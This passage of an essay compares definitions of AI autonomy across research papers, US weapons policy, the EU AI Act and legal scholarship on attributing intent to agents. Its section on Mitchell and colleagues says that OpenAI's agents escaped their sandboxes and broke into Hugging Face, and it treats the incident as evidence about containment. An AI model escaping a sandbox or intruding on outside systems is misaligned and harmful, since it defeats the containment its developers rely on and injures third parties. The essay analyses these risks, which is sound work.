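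Under the user-role scale, autonomy is a design choice because a developer can change when an agent must stop and ask without changing the model, the tools or the computer. A better model does not have to be given more autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* therefore proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

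The paper's proposed test partly undoes this separation. Testers would run the agent without help, then gradually add help from a user until it reached a pass mark. The least help it needed would set its level. The coding agent might repair 60% of faults alone, 80% when a user can approve its actions, and 95% when it can also ask for advice. It would then be at level 5 with a pass mark of 50%, level 4 with 75%, and level 3 with 90%. A better model would also raise the level, even if the developer changed none of the rules about asking permission. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability, so this problem is common.

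Some ordinary arrangements are hard to assign to a single level. By default, Claude Code plans its own work but asks the user to approve each action. The planning suggests level 3 or 4, while the approval of every action fits level 1. A simpler OECD scale, reproduced by Lassiter and Bent, avoids this problem by classifying only how the system acts. The system may only recommend an action, act if a person approves, act unless a person stops it, or act with no person involved. Sheridan and Verplank had included all four options in 1978.

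### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use another scale to argue that developers should not build systems at its highest level. The scale ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. At successive levels above that, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, which tool to call, and whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They call a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

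Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk as they give up more control. A model that only answers questions can give a wrong answer, but an agent that acts on its answers can compound the error over many steps. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in ways they didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also recall that in 1980 US computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

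All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the next year after escaping their sandboxes. The break-in strongly supports the worry about containment. The broader claim about risk rests on a review of products, news reports and research. The review explains why risk could grow with autonomy, but it doesn't compare how often agents at each level do harm.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the opposing view that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also urges caution about its highest level of autonomy, but says it may be justified where a user's interventions would make the results worse, or where the agent cannot affect the outside world.

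Mitchell and colleagues recommend how much control people should keep, so they are choosing where to draw the line. Such a line can still be principled if there are good reasons for where it falls. Countries can defend a limit on drivers' blood alcohol with evidence about crashes, but a limit on how many glasses a driver had used would be harder to defend because it would be a poor measure of the danger.

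Whether a system writes and runs code is also a rather poor measure of how much control people have lost. Voyager does so constantly, but inside Minecraft it can't do much damage. An agent that only picks from a fixed set of tools ranks lower, yet it could empty a bank account if one of those tools transfers money. A coding agent reaches the top level when it writes and runs a ten-line test, even if its user approves both steps.

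The condition about constraints improves the definition, but it makes full autonomy depend on how secure the sandbox is. OpenAI intended its sandboxes to contain its agents. Under this definition, the agents were fully autonomous because the sandboxes failed, and fixing the sandboxes would have made the same agents semi-autonomous.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quotes the Pentagon's scientific advisers as saying that the original 2012 version allowed them but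 required a much more rigorous review.

The definition doesn't mention intelligence, learning or goals. A ship's gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous, even if a sailor can override it. A land mine seems to qualify too, since it goes off when someone steps on it, with no further action by the person who laid it, but the directive lists mines as an exception. That exception is reasonable in a policy, but it would be odd in a factual account of which machines make decisions.

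Whether a weapon can pick a target is still largely a factual question that engineers can test on a firing range. The difficult cases depend on what the operator has already selected. If he fires a missile at a convoy and the missile picks which truck to hit, he has selected a specific group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. If he sets it to hit any tank that enters a valley in the next hour, two officers who know all the facts might disagree about whether he has selected anything.

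The reason for this line is fairly clear. When a weapon selects the target, a person may never have judged whether that particular vehicle is lawful to attack. Target selection is a better indicator of this problem than writing code is of a loss of control. The directive accordingly requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same reason would apply even if the machine's choice were as simple as a thermostat's.

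Governments are also negotiating over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. They asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement by the treaty's 2026 review conference. A draft the group discussed in 2025 described such a weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. This is close to the American definition but arguably broader, because it could include a weapon that identifies a target without having selected it.

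The group works by consensus, so one government can block wording that the others accept. Lundgren and Wood's concern about definitions that prejudge a debate is practical here, because a government that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to favour a definition that excludes it.

### Any level above zero

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a much lower threshold. It defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which, according to the preamble, means some degree of independence from human involvement. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets the phrase as excluding systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A program that needs a person to type in every input can still qualify if it produces the output by itself.

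A thermostat and a payroll program would both meet this part of the definition. Most such systems fail a further condition, that the system must infer from its input how to generate its output. According to the preamble, this excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. A spam filter that learned from examples meets both conditions, though few people would say it decides for itself.

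The Act draws its line according to how a system works, in order to settle which products the law covers. The heavier duties depend mostly on what people use a system for, such as choosing whom to hire. Autonomy comes up again in the rules for high-risk systems, which require human oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act gives no numbered scale for autonomy.

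### Intent without a legal person

The AI Act also leaves other laws to settle most questions about who pays for harm, as Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 Stanford article. Many of those laws depend on whether somebody acted intentionally, but an AI agent may do something that no person intended. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

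Courts have long done something similar with people and companies. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge to them, although a company has no mind of its own.

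Gervais and Nay propose that judges consider five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system chose methods that nobody had given it.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept working toward the same objective.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design predictably led people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** how hard it is to reconstruct why it acted as it did.
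- **Deployment context:** how much was at stake, and how vulnerable its users were.

To test whether present agents show goal persistence, researchers asked one to build a small web server with a login, and sabotaged the work with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never replaced its objective, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when all the kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs were then hopeless and it had to start again with a different approach. This is good evidence of persistence, but the researchers had assigned the goal and gave the agent no competing one, so the test was easier than the one in which Menon and colleagues put fund managers under pressure to cut emissions.

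Only the first two factors describe the system's own conduct. Opacity depends partly on how much investigators understand, so using it to describe the machine would raise the same problem as List's appeal to feasible explanations. It makes more sense as a rule about evidence. An injured person shouldn't lose a case just because the company that controls a product can't explain what the product did. Gervais and Nay say that the factors justify attributing intent but don't establish that it exists.

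They reject making the AI a legal person. If a company tells an agent to get the best terms it can for a software licence, and the agent accepts a clause nobody there had considered, the company can still be bound, because its decision to use the agent counts as the intent. Treating the agent as a person could shift the blame to something a court can't usefully fine, shame or deter. The law already treats dogs in roughly this way. A dog pursues goals and adapts to obstacles, but when it bites someone, a court can make the owner pay without asking what the dog intended.

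Gervais and Nay reject the objection that an AI whose conduct counts as intentional is already a legal person in all but name. They argue that personhood brings a whole set of rights and duties, whereas attributing intent applies to one legal question at a time. An AI's conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Its developers, its users or the companies that deployed it would be responsible.

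This makes the test a decision about responsibility, with reasons a court can state and a losing party can challenge. But Gervais and Nay don't assign weights to the factors, so two judges could accept the same facts about the licence agent and still disagree about whether it acted intentionally.
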